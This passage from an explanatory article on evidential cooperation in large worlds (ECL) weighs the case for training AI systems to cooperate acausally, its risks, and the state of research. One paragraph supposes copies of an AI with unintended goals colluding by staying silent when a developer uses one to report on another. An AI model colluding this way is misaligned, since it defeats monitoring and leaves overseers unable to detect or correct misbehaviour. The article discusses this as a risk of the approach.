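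Supporters of ECL also argue that committing early preserves influence that we might lose as we learn more about other civilisations. And if we genuinely try to build cooperative AI, this is evidence that similar civilisations are trying too. Some of them will succeed, which would benefit our values even if we fail.

One argument for waiting is that philosophers may well not settle the dispute over decision theory before developers build very powerful AI systems. Researchers who try to make AI systems cooperate acausally also have less time for alignment, and an additional training goal could make alignment harder.

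The attempt could also backfire. *Implications of ECL* points out that no formal decision theory yet protects an agent from being harmed by what it learns, so an AI system that thought about distant agents too early might lose influence over them. It might also rush to commit to a tough bargaining position before others do, which can leave everyone worse off. Finnveden suggests it may be better to keep early AI systems away from these subjects until they and we are more competent. But he also thinks ECL may discourage hasty commitments, because they are uncooperative.

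A system that cooperates with distant strangers because they reason as it does would have an even stronger reason to cooperate with its own copies. If a developer uses one copy to report misbehaviour by another, and both have goals the developer didn't intend, each might keep quiet because its own silence is evidence that the other will too.

These risks are mainly a reason not to train AI systems to act on ECL now. People can research ECL without committing to anything, although Oesterheld notes that research can in theory do harm if someone investigates whether a compromise benefits her before committing to it.

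### The state of the research

Few people work on ECL. CLR says ECL is not currently one of its research priorities, although it and its predecessor did some of the main work. Its reading list has nothing dated between 2018 and 2023, nine pieces for 2023, and no heading later than 2025. Oesterheld found very little earlier work on the values of evolved agents elsewhere, and he did not expect academics to take up a subject whose answers nobody can test.

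He still discusses the idea in public. The Filan Cabinet (2025), a podcast, released an interview with him about it in August 2025.

Others have arrived at ECL by asking how people might divide the resources of space. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a million people each own a distant galaxy after AI has transformed society. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. As in the earlier example of 100 agents, they all gain if everyone chooses the shared good. Forethought tentatively recommends distributing power relatively widely, improving people's ability to coordinate, and encouraging ECL. The galaxy owners could also sign an ordinary agreement if they could enforce it, so ECL would matter most to those who could not reach or trust one another.
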